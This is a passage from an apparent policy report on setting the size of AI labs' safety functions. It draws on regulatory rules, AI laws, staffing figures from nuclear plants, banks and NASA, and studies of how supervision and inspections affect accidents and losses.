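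Bank regulators concentrate on the job security of the person who runs the risk function. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, called in its 2015 corporate governance principles for an independent risk function under a chief risk officer. The officer should have no responsibility for earning revenue, should have direct access to the board, and should be removed only with the board's approval. A bank that removes the officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

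In 2014, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) made similar terms enforceable in its heightened standards for large banks. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and annual pay of each chief risk executive, and no head of a business unit may oversee the risk function. If a bank falls short, the OCC can order it to submit a plan and then enforce that plan. The standards applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion.

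In shipping, the International Safety Management Code requires each operator to designate at least one person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. One person is enough, however large the fleet. The designated person monitors the safety of every ship and must ensure that each gets adequate resources and support from shore. The captain, not the designated person, can refuse to sail, and the captain's authority over safety decisions overrides the company's.

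An AI lab could adopt any of these rules without deciding what share of its staff or spending should go to safety. But terms like "adequate" and "sufficient" are hard to enforce. An inspector can count 100 safety managers in an afternoon, but to judge whether a team is free from schedule pressure, they have to read about past disputes and find out who won.

### Britain's gross disproportion test

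Britain's main safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, requires employers to do whatever is "reasonably practicable" to protect their workers and anyone else their business puts at risk. It sets no figure for safety staffing or spending and prescribes no structure. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. An employer escapes the duty only if it can prove that this burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

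A firm following the marginal rule wouldn't buy a measure that costs £100,000 and prevents £40,000 of expected harm. The British test would probably require the firm to buy it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. No court or regulator has fixed the exact multiple. Nuclear inspectors have started from figures that the Health and Safety Executive gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in the 1980s: up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones.

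The multiple fits easily into the formula from the economic models. If D is the multiple, the firm must keep spending until another unit of money prevents only 1/D units of loss, and the amount becomes

s = ln(D·k·p0·L) / k

The table shows the required spending as a share of one year's research budget, again with a 10% chance of disaster without safety work (p0).

| Effectiveness k | Loss L | Marginal rule (D = 1) | D = 3 | D = 10 |
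|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 46% | 57% | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 50 | 10 | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 110% | 230% |

The British test changes the answer most when safety work is weak, and hardly at all when it is very effective. In the last row, the lab would spend nothing under the marginal rule but more than the whole research budget under a multiple of three. The test also counts harm to everyone, which removes the gap between the lab's losses and society's.

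The test is also hardest to apply in that last row. To require a measure, an inspector needs some idea of what it does, and usually gets this from established good practice in the industry. Frontier AI has little of that yet. For a lab, the test would probably work best on known measures with known costs, such as better locks on the model's weights, and worst on open-ended research.

### AI law in December 2026

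The most detailed rules on a lab's safety resources are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

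In that chapter, signatories commit to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the company. The split resembles the three lines model, with separate roles for owning risks, for supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and for internal assurance. The executive in charge of monitoring can't also run research or product development. Signatories must give these people "appropriate" resources, listed as staff, money, access to information and computing power. The code sets no amount for any of these, so a lab that uses 3% of its compute for safety and one that uses 30% could both claim to comply.

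California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure and sets no minimum for safety staff, spending or compute. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes its internal governance. It must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and update its directors on those concerns at least every quarter.

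California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a lab's framework committed a tenth of its research compute to safety, the state could in principle enforce that commitment. The lab could later remove it, but would have to publish and justify the change. Labs can therefore use the framework to make a commitment on safety's share binding, though the penalties also give them a reason to leave it out.

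Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Neither version required developers to devote a set share of staff or spending to safety.

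Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three pending federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

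Transformer's comparison mentions no minimum safety share in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common limit on capabilities research in Gan's model because it could restrain that research directly. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

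## How many people and how much money other hazardous industries use

Few laws set the size of a safety function, so most firms choose it themselves. Researchers and official bodies have measured safety functions in several industries, and their figures range from 0.16% of a budget to a quarter of a workforce. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

### Nuclear power plants

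Nuclear plants have the most detailed count. Around 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the median number of staff in each of 43 functions at 67 plants in North America and western Europe. The table lists those functions concerned mainly with safety and security.

| Function | One reactor | Two reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 119 (16.3%) | 128 (12.6%) |
| Radiation protection | 29 (4.0%) | 42 (4.2%) |
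| Quality assurance | 8 (1.1%) | 11 (1.1%) |
| Quality control | 7 (1.0%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Nuclear safety review | 6 (0.8%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Licensing | 7 (1.0%) | 9 (0.9%) |
| Emergency planning | 5 (0.7%) | 5 (0.5%) |
| Environment, workplace safety and fire | 6 (0.8%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Total of these functions | 187 (25.5%) | 216 (21.3%) |
| All plant staff | 732 | 1,012 |

Security staff guard the site, control who enters it and run fitness-for-duty checks on workers. A one-reactor plant has as many security staff as maintenance workers, and more security staff than operators. Excluding security, the functions in the table account for 68 people, or 9.3% of staff.

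Most of the radiation protection staff are technicians who take measurements around the plant. Others monitor workers' doses or plan jobs to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. These staff control a hazard day to day, so they would be in the first line under the three lines model.

Independent oversight is much smaller. Quality assurance staff audit whether the plant follows its own quality programme. Nuclear safety reviewers study abnormal events, examine proposed changes to the operating licence, advise management on overall safety and handle employees' concerns. Together these two groups make up 14 of 732 people (1.9%) at a one-reactor plant and 17 of 1,012 (1.7%) at a two-reactor plant. Quality control inspectors examine welds and deliveries, and check maintenance work at set points before the crew can carry on. Including them raises the shares to 2.9% and 2.4%.

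Someone could therefore say that either 2% or 25% of the staff at a one-reactor plant work in safety. Both figures leave out the plant's 32 trainers and the safety work that operators, maintenance crews and engineers do as part of their jobs.

These staffing figures also leave out government inspectors. The IAEA suggests that a country starting a nuclear programme needs a core regulatory staff of about 40 to 60, and perhaps 100 to 150 at the peak. Even 40 is nearly three times the 14 people who do independent oversight inside a one-reactor plant. A plant with a small oversight team may still get a lot of checking, because people outside the plant do much of it.

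The 67 plants were only about 15% of the world's total, and their staffing varied widely around the medians. Some plants opened with few staff and added more as rules developed, while others kept many of their construction staff and reduced numbers slowly. The IAEA offers the figures as a general guide and "not for developing specific target staffing levels".

### Banks and other regulated companies

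Banks employ many people in compliance, but there are better figures for the cost of this work than for the number of staff. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory compliance. They rated how closely each of the 19,636 tasks in an official database of occupations relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces. This method covers compliance officers and the relevant parts of other jobs, such as those of environmental technicians.

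From 2002 to 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on regulatory tasks under the narrowest definition and 3.33% under the broadest, which includes tax compliance. These averages cover almost every private industry, from restaurants to oil companies, and much of the regulatory work has nothing to do with physical danger.

Firms vary widely around the average. The median firm spent less than 1% under the narrow definition, and a few spent more than 10%. Industry explains only about 36% of the variation between workplaces, and the year and the state explain almost none, so nearly 64% is unexplained. An industry average is therefore a weak guide to what any one company does.

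Small banks report much higher shares. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents US state bank regulators, surveys community banks every year. Siems (2025), in *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, analysed the answers from 2015 to 2024. The smallest quarter of banks attributed 11.0% to 15.5% of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year, while the largest quarter attributed 5.6% to 9.6%. In 2024, banks in the smallest quarter each had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest quarter each had more than $922 million.

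The bankers estimated these shares themselves, and they have a reason to make regulation look expensive. Only about one US bank in ten answered the question each year, and the banks that find compliance most burdensome may have been the most likely to respond. The gap between small and large banks is probably more reliable than the shares themselves, because it appeared in all ten years and both groups had the same reason to exaggerate.

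Very large banks sometimes disclose headcounts. In a 2014 letter to shareholders that Trebbi and colleagues quote, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase wrote that the bank would have added 13,000 employees from the start of 2012 to the end of 2014 to support its "regulatory, compliance and control effort". This figure is an increase, so it doesn't show what share of the bank's employees did this work.

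### Medicines

Drug companies have to run clinical trials before they can sell a medicine. The cost of these trials is only partly safety spending, because they also test whether the drug works.

Regulators want evidence that a drug is both safe and effective, because neither is enough to justify selling it. Patients may accept hair loss and nausea from a drug that cures cancer, but not from a hay fever tablet. A drug with no side effects can still hurt people if it doesn't work and they take it instead of one that does. In the first, small trials of a drug, researchers mostly look for side effects and a tolerable dose. In later, larger trials, doctors typically give some patients the drug and others a comparison treatment, then record who recovers and who has side effects.

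Drug trials use the same patients, scans and blood tests to find out whether a drug works and whether it is safe, so there is no natural way to divide the cost between the two. Counting the whole trial as safety work would greatly overstate what drug companies spend on safety, since they would have to pay for much of it anyway to find out whether the drug works. If only the monitoring of side effects is counted, the figure leaves out the cost of recruiting and treating the patients, which the monitoring depends on.

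Compliance work in drug factories is easier to separate from other work. A 2007 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration more power over drug safety, and in 2008 the agency amended its manufacturing rules in areas such as quality control, record-keeping and training. Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages going to regulatory tasks then rose sharply at drug makers but barely changed at other chemical manufacturers.

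### Software and testing at NASA

NASA pays a separate group to test whether its most critical software meets its requirements and does what its users need, a process called independent verification and validation. NASA asks for three kinds of independence: the checkers use their own expertise to assess the work, they belong to a separate organisation that chooses what to test and when, and their budget is held outside the development organisation. The financial separation is not complete, because a project may also pay for the service directly.

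*NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) reports that the programme had 273 people in May 2014, including 224 contractors and 44 civil servants, and a budget of $39.1 million for the year. Counting only civil servants would leave out most of the staff.

About a third of the budget went on facilities and running the programme. The remaining $25.5 million paid for verification of 13 projects, an average of about $2 million each. Some of the overhead was avoidable. NASA had agreed to pay the running costs of a building in West Virginia that it didn't own, and in 2010 it spent nearly $1 million on a new roof there.

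For a share of NASA's spending, the best match of years is 2024. One reader's online notes on the *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* put the safety office's contribution to independent verification at $39.2 million. The agency's total budget that year was $24,877 million, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), which makes the share 0.16%. (The same notes record a request to cut the contribution to $9.9 million in 2026. Congress gave NASA $24.4 billion in total for 2026, close to the 2024 level, as The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* shows, so the request is a poor guide to what the programme received.)

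The 0.16% understates the effort. Some of the money for independent verification is in other budget lines, such as the management budget of a programme of small astronomy missions. The total also includes rockets, fuel and astronauts' salaries, while independent verification covers only software, and only on some projects. NASA's software requirement *SWE-141* covers missions in the agency's top category, second-category missions whose payloads it is least willing to lose, and any others that a senior official selects. Independent verification would be a much larger share of those missions' software budgets.

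Ordinary testing by a project's own team costs far more than independent checking. In 2024, NASA put the development cost of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope at $3,004 million. Integration and testing, which covers assembling the parts as well as checking that they work, accounts for $331 million of that, or 11%. The original estimate was $183 million, or 6.3%. Part of the increase may be an accounting change, since a catch-all category shrank by $852 million while most of the others grew. The telescope carries no crew, so the testing protects an expensive instrument rather than lives.

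### The figures together

| What the figure counts | Share | Of what | Year | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory tasks, narrow definition | 1.34% | Wage bill of the average US firm | 2002–14 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Regulatory tasks, broad definition | 3.33% | Wage bill of the average US firm | 2002–14 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Compliance, smallest quarter of community banks | 11.0–15.5% | Personnel costs | 2015–24 | Siems |
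| Compliance, largest quarter of community banks | 5.6–9.6% | Personnel costs | 2015–24 | Siems |
| Quality assurance and nuclear safety review | 1.7–1.9% | Nuclear plant staff | About 2010 | IAEA |
| Radiation protection | 4.0–4.2% | Nuclear plant staff | About 2010 | IAEA |
| Security | 12.6–16.3% | Nuclear plant staff | About 2010 | IAEA |
| Integration and testing, Roman telescope | 11% | Development cost | 2024 | NASA |
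| Independent software verification | 0.16% | NASA's total budget | 2024 | NASA for the total, a reader's notes for the spending |

The last row is the weakest evidence, and the nuclear counts and the wage study are the strongest, because neither relies on firms' own estimates of how much of their work is for safety or compliance.

### How definitions change the figures

In Trebbi and colleagues' data, the estimate of what US businesses spent on regulatory compliance in 2014 more than triples between the narrowest and broadest definitions. The narrowest counts labour alone and gives $79 billion. Including firms that sell compliance services, such as law firms, raises this to $103 billion. The broad definition of regulatory labour brings it to $239 billion, and adding equipment makes it $289 billion.

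The choice of denominator matters as much. In the 2015 survey of community banks, compliance accounted for 11% of personnel costs. The trade publication Dodd Frank Update ran the headline *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015). Net income is what remains after a bank has paid its costs, so a bad year for lending would raise that percentage even if the bank spent the same on compliance.

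Counts of all nuclear staff vary too. In 2002, US plants with one reactor averaged 853 people and those with two averaged 1,145, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Those figures are 17% and 13% above the IAEA's totals. They include long-term contractors and head-office staff, while the IAEA counts only direct plant staff. Some of the gap may also come from the different years and countries, and from comparing averages with medians.

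How well wages measure compliance effort depends on the industry. Trebbi and colleagues cite industry surveys in which labour made up 94% of compliance costs at US financial firms but only 68% at manufacturers, which also have to buy equipment. A bank and a chemical plant that spend the same share of their wages on compliance could therefore be making quite different efforts.

### How regulation changes the figures

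Firms hire compliance staff when rules tighten, as the drug makers did after 2008. Trebbi and colleagues made similar comparisons for three other industries. The regulatory share of wages rose at credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees, while it stayed flat at other lenders that don't take deposits. After the 2010 health care reform, the share rose at hospitals relative to animal hospitals, which the reform didn't cover.

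Oil and gas is the most informative case, because its rules were loosened and later tightened. In 2005 Congress exempted oil and gas facilities from some environmental regulations, and the share fell. The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 led to much stricter rules, and the share rose quickly. Firms were responding to what the government required, since drilling had presumably not become safer in 2005. Their staffing therefore partly reflects past political decisions, including reactions to disasters.

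Some critics think nuclear staffing reflects regulation more than danger. Devanney, in *Manning Madness*, notes that many gas-fired plants run with nobody on site and that a 450-megawatt coal plant in North Carolina needed 14 people per shift. He proposes requiring nuclear plants to have only the ordinary industrial security of a large chemical plant or a dam. Security accounts for 119 of the 732 jobs at the median one-reactor plant, so this change alone could remove a large part of what looks like the industry's safety effort. Whether that would be wise depends on how likely an attack is and what the guards would prevent, and staff counts don't measure either.

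### How firm size changes the figures

By the IAEA's median figures, a two-reactor nuclear plant has 65% more operators than a one-reactor plant and 45% more radiation protection staff, but only 8% more security staff, since a site needs a guarded fence whether it holds one reactor or two. Both plants have the same number of nuclear safety reviewers, quality control inspectors and emergency planners.

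The second reactor adds 280 people, of whom 29 work in the safety and security functions in the first table. That is about 10% of the extra staff, compared with 25.5% of the staff at a one-reactor plant. These numbers are approximate because they compare different plants. Other staff also become more productive at a larger site. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* reports 0.94 staff per megawatt of capacity at one-reactor plants and 0.58 at two-reactor plants.

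A simple formula describes the pattern. Suppose a company needs F safety staff whatever its size, plus a fraction v of its total staff N. Its safety share is then

F/N + v

If a company has ten safety staff whatever its size (F = 10) plus 2% of its workforce (v = 2%), safety's share is 7% at a company of 200 people and 2.2% at one of 5,000. The small company's share is higher because the ten fixed staff make up more of its workforce, not because it is more cautious.

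Banks follow this pattern closely. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* used a survey of 469 banks to calculate compliance costs in 2014 as a share of noninterest expenses (all running costs except the interest a bank pays). The table separates the highest-rated banks from the rest.

| Bank's assets | Highest-rated banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| $100 million to $250 million | 5.9% | 5.9% |
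| $250 million to $500 million | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Size makes a much larger difference than rating. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of seven banks also found the highest share at those with less than $1 billion in assets, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Smaller Banks Face Largest Proportional Regulatory Burden*.

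Small banks also rely on outsiders for compliance. The smallest quarter of banks in Siems' data attributed 49% to 64% of their consulting costs to compliance, compared with 19% to 30% for the largest quarter. A small bank may not have enough work for a full-time specialist in each set of rules, so it hires one for a few days. The smallest banks also attributed a larger share of their legal costs to compliance in every year, but the gap was statistically significant only in 2017. In the newest survey, CSBS (2025) found that community banks of all sizes attributed slightly more than a quarter of their consulting costs and more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs to compliance.

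Across all industries, Trebbi and colleagues found that the share of wages spent on regulatory compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, the share is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. They attribute the rise to rules that exempt small firms, and the fall to large firms handing the work to specialists. They found no sign that differences in how inspectors treat small and large firms explain the pattern.

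The two findings are probably compatible. A small restaurant is exempt from many rules that apply to a chain, but a small bank must obey most banking rules from the day it opens. With few exemptions for small banks, fixed costs make the compliance share fall with size from the start. Trebbi and colleagues' measure also leaves out the outside advisers that small banks rely on, but this probably explains little of the difference, because advisers account for only about 3% of compliance costs in finance and 9% in manufacturing.

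Size can therefore make a comparison between two companies misleading in either direction. The larger company may have a lower share of safety staff only because of its size. But a large firm that copies another large firm's percentage could still have too few safety staff if its products are more varied or its risks are growing faster than its staff.

### Why common practice may not be enough

Any of these organisations could be spending too little on safety, or too much. NASA fell short of its own standard in 2014, when its engineers identified 17 projects whose software was critical enough for independent verification but the agency had money for only 13. The other four had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency's rules for such cases didn't explicitly require projects to document why they had accepted the risk.

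The inspector general mainly advised spending the existing budget better. Cutting the costs of the West Virginia building could save up to $9.7 million over four years. At about $2 million per project, this would pay for roughly one more project a year.

More verification doesn't always help. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried independent verification on two medium-sized projects for calculating spacecraft trajectories and orientation, and compared them with two similar earlier projects. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that independent verification improved neither the process nor the product. Two projects are too few to support a general conclusion, but the result is a reason not to treat a large verification budget as proof that software is safer.

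Staffing at US nuclear plants has fallen so much that a company using the industry average as its benchmark would have reached very different answers in 1985 and 2002. Plants had 1,500 workers or more per reactor at the peak in the 1970s and 1980s, according to POWER's *Benchmarking Nuclear Plant Staffing*. By 2002 the average one-reactor plant had 853. Output rose over the same period, from around 60% of plants' maximum through much of the 1980s to about 90% after 2000.

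POWER asked whether the cuts had gone so far that plants had lost important capabilities, and pointed to a rise in worker fatigue incidents since 2000. New federal guidelines on fatigue took effect in October 2009. They limit working hours and set a minimum number of days off, but leave each plant to work out how many people it needs to cover its shifts.

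## Studies linking the amount of oversight to accidents and losses

To find out how much harm oversight staff prevent, researchers have to compare similar organisations with different amounts of oversight and count what goes wrong at each. An industry's usual staffing level doesn't show this. Few researchers have managed such a comparison, and the best-known staffing ratio from one comes from hospitals.

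### Infection-control nurses

In the 1970s, the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) tested whether American hospitals' programmes to prevent hospital-acquired infections were working. The researchers randomly sampled 338 hospitals with different levels of infection control and estimated infection rates from the charts of about 339,000 patients admitted in 1970 or 1975–76.

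In 1985, Haley and colleagues reported that the most effective hospital infection-control programmes reduced infection rates by 32%. These programmes combined organised surveillance and control, a trained infection-control physician, a system for telling surgeons their infection rates, and one infection-control nurse per 250 beds. At hospitals without an effective programme, the infection rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976.

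A 250-bed American hospital today typically employs well over a thousand people, so one nurse is less than 0.1% of its staff. The CDC, the US public health agency, cites an estimate that the programmes cost $60,000 a year per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million for all US hospitals. Hospital infections cost about $4 billion a year, so the programmes would pay for themselves by preventing 6% of infections. Preventing 32% would save about five times what the programmes cost.

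SENIC can't show how much of the 32% was due to the nurse, because the figure covers all parts of the programme together. Hospitals also chose their own programmes, so those with good ones may have been better run in other ways. And a programme might change what staff write in patients' charts, which is where the researchers looked for infections. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program* describes a separate test of this last possibility, which the researchers ran at one hospital.

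Hospitals were slow to adopt the full package. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) estimates that the share of infections prevented nationwide had risen from 6% to only 9%. The share of hospitals reporting infection rates to individual surgeons had fallen from 19% to 13%.

Later writers have mostly argued for more nurses per bed. *A comparative analysis of cluster based interventions on healthcare-associated infections*, from a Chinese hospital, cites recent ratios between one nurse per 152 beds and one per 69. The hospital had about one per 200 in 2020. Its infection rate was 22% lower in 2020–24 than in the previous five years, but it had changed many other things too, and the pandemic began in 2020.

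The case for more staff seems to rest mainly on how much the job has grown. Four American professional societies make this argument in the *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS multisociety position paper*, which notes that hospitals have become much larger and more complex since SENIC. The paper recommends no staffing ratio, only "ample time for completion" of the work. Pogorzelska-Maziarz, Monsees and colleagues (2025), in *Infection Preventionist and Hospital Epidemiologist Staffing in Acute Care Hospitals*, say there is still little data on what effective staffing would be. The one ratio based on outcomes is therefore about 50 years out of date, and nobody seems to have produced a newer one from outcome data.

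Trials haven't confirmed the benefit either. *Effectiveness of Infection Control Teams in Reducing Healthcare-Associated Infections* reviews nine trials that randomly assigned groups of patients or staff in hospitals, nursing homes and a dialysis unit. It found no significant evidence that the teams reduced infections or the resulting deaths, though nurses followed the rules better when the team worked with link nurses, its contacts on the wards. All nine trials had a high risk of bias, so they are only weak evidence that the teams have no effect.

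*Evaluation of the implementation of WHO infection prevention and control core components* compared intensive-care units in Turkish hospitals that had advanced infection-control programmes with units in hospitals that had intermediate ones. The hospitals with advanced programmes had lower infection rates in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the ninth, but only one difference was statistically significant.

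The strangest result comes from a study of 18,261 patients in 119 Portuguese hospitals, *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* (Malheiro, Gomes and colleagues, 2024). In surgical departments, the odds of a wound infection were eight to eleven times higher at hospitals with more infection-control nurses per bed than at those in the lowest quarter. In medical departments, however, the odds of a catheter infection were about 60% lower at hospitals in the top quarter for these nurses than in the bottom quarter.

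### Why simple comparisons mislead

Infection-control nurses presumably don't cause a tenfold increase in wound infections. Malheiro and colleagues suggest that hospitals with more of these nurses find and record more infections, and that hospitals with many infections hire more of these nurses. The second explanation is reverse causation, where the harm leads to the oversight.

Reverse causation can make useful oversight look harmful. Suppose risky factories have a 20% chance of an accident each year, safe factories have a 4% chance, and a safety team halves the chance at either. If only the risky factories have safety teams, their chance falls to 10%, still above the 4% at factories without one. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that safety teams more than double the risk.

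Better record-keeping can also raise reported injury rates. Levine (2012), an economist who studies workplace inspections, told a House subcommittee that the rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, soon after the government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

Luck can make inspections look more effective than they are. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector visits. If inspectors go where injuries have spiked, they will seem to have caused the improvement.

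To avoid these problems, researchers look for differences in oversight that are unrelated to risk, such as those caused by an office move or a lottery.

### Bank supervision

In September 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations (thrifts) in five southern US states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisors resigned rather than move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, report that 37 of the 48 staff left and only two field agents remained to watch almost 500 thrifts. (Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.) The shortage lasted about two years.

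The thrifts took more risks than thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. They moved an extra 3.5 to 5 percentage points of their assets into risky property investments on average, and more than 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital rose relative to other thrifts', but only through accounting tricks, while their core capital fell by about 1% of assets.

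In early 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts arrived for six weeks of intensive examinations. The extra risk-taking stopped, even though the newcomers knew nothing about the local thrifts.

Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether something else about the region was responsible. Similar commercial banks in the same states had different supervisors and showed no such change. Excluding Texas, which had a property boom, made almost no difference to the results. Arkansas thrifts also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil.

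The loss of supervisors raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30%, or about 24 extra failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the insurance fund. This estimate is less certain than the finding that risk-taking increased. It takes the relationship between risky investments and failure in other districts and applies it to the extra risk in this one, a calculation the paper calls naive. The episode was also extreme, because supervision nearly vanished just after Congress had let thrifts make riskier investments. It is therefore weak evidence of what a 10% cut would do.

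The best evidence on smaller changes in oversight comes from the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors spend on each bank. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, estimate that doubling the hours lowers a bank's chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means that the bank fails or gets one of the two worst supervisory ratings.

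Banks with those ratings get more than three times as many hours as the safest banks, so a plain comparison is badly distorted by reverse causation. When Eisenbach and colleagues ran one, the effect was close to zero. They therefore relied on differences in hours that had other causes, such as how busy a district's supervisors were with other banks, or whether a small bank had recently had its two-yearly examination. The result depends on these causes having no other connection to the bank's risk. Supervisors also assign the ratings that help define severe stress, so the outcome isn't fully independent of the oversight.

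The estimate for outright failure is harder to interpret. It implies that doubling the hours lowers the chance of failure by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 0.5%. A probability can't go below zero, so the estimate is at best a guide to the effect of small changes in hours.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares banks of the same size that received different amounts of supervision. Supervisors in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts give extra attention to the district's largest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top in one district may get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks much lower in another. The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans than the banks they were matched with, and their growth and profits were no worse. A 20% increase in supervisors' hours went with a 9% to 10%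 fall in the volatility of earnings. Hirtle and colleagues concede that the top-ranked banks might differ in ways the study couldn't measure, such as how much competition they face.

### Workplace inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. It counted injuries from insurance claims, and inspections give firms no new reason to record those differently.

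The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also used lotteries to decide which high-injury workplaces to inspect. The same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, studied 13,251 workplaces from these lotteries. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the analysis they had planned in advance, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Their 2023 paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later gave estimates from the same programme.

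Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied that programme differently. OSHA gave workplaces priority for inspection if their injury rate was above a cutoff, and Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it.

| Study | Effect of an inspection | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 9.4% fewer injuries | At least five years |
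| Arnold Ventures | 4% fewer injuries causing days off work (p = 0.07) | Year of inspection and next three |
| Johnson and colleagues | 9% fewer serious injuries | Five years |
| Li and Singleton | 20% lower rate of injuries causing days off, lighter duties or a job transfer | First year only |

The inspections in the California study were random, but the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. The study also found no detectable harm to sales, jobs or firms' survival.

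The federal lottery is a stronger design and gave a smaller effect in the planned analysis. Its 4% may be lower than the later 9% partly because 24% of the workplaces that weren't chosen were inspected within the next three years anyway. This made the two groups more alike, and the 4% doesn't adjust for it. Even at 4%, an inspection prevented 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $4,250 per injury prevented, not counting what employers spent to fix the hazards.

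Li and Singleton found no effect on the other injury rates they examined, or in later years. A Summit Consulting report they cite used the same method on a single year's data and found only a small, statistically insignificant effect. Several older studies compared workplaces inspected early in the year with those inspected late and mostly found no effect, but those inspected early tend to have more accidents, which could have hidden a benefit.

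### Diminishing returns

The marginal rule requires an estimate of what the next unit of oversight would prevent, and none of these studies measures how that amount changes as oversight grows. SENIC compared whole programmes, and the inspection studies mostly compared one inspection with none. Eisenbach and colleagues come closest, but they measured hours on a logarithmic scale. Their model therefore assumes diminishing returns, because going from 100 hours to 200 lowers a bank's underlying risk by as much as going from 200 to 400.

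There is better evidence that the benefit depends on where the oversight goes. In the same study, doubling the hours made almost no difference at the safest banks but lowered the chance of severe stress by about 8 percentage points at banks rated 3 or worse on the five-point scale. Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where they were likely to help most. An agency that already did this would get less from each added inspection, because the workplaces likely to benefit most would already be on its list.

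After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted attention to large banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shift lowered risk at large banks but raised it by more at small ones. The shift may still have been the right choice, since a large bank does more damage when it fails.

These results also help explain why safety's share tends to fall as organizations grow. A bank with twice the assets needs only about 50% more supervisory hours for the same chance of distress. If AI labs were similar, a lab that doubled in size could reduce its safety share by a quarter without becoming less safe. But banks grow partly by making more of the same kinds of loan, whereas a lab that doubles its research may be creating new kinds of risk.

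### When the overseers are outside the firm

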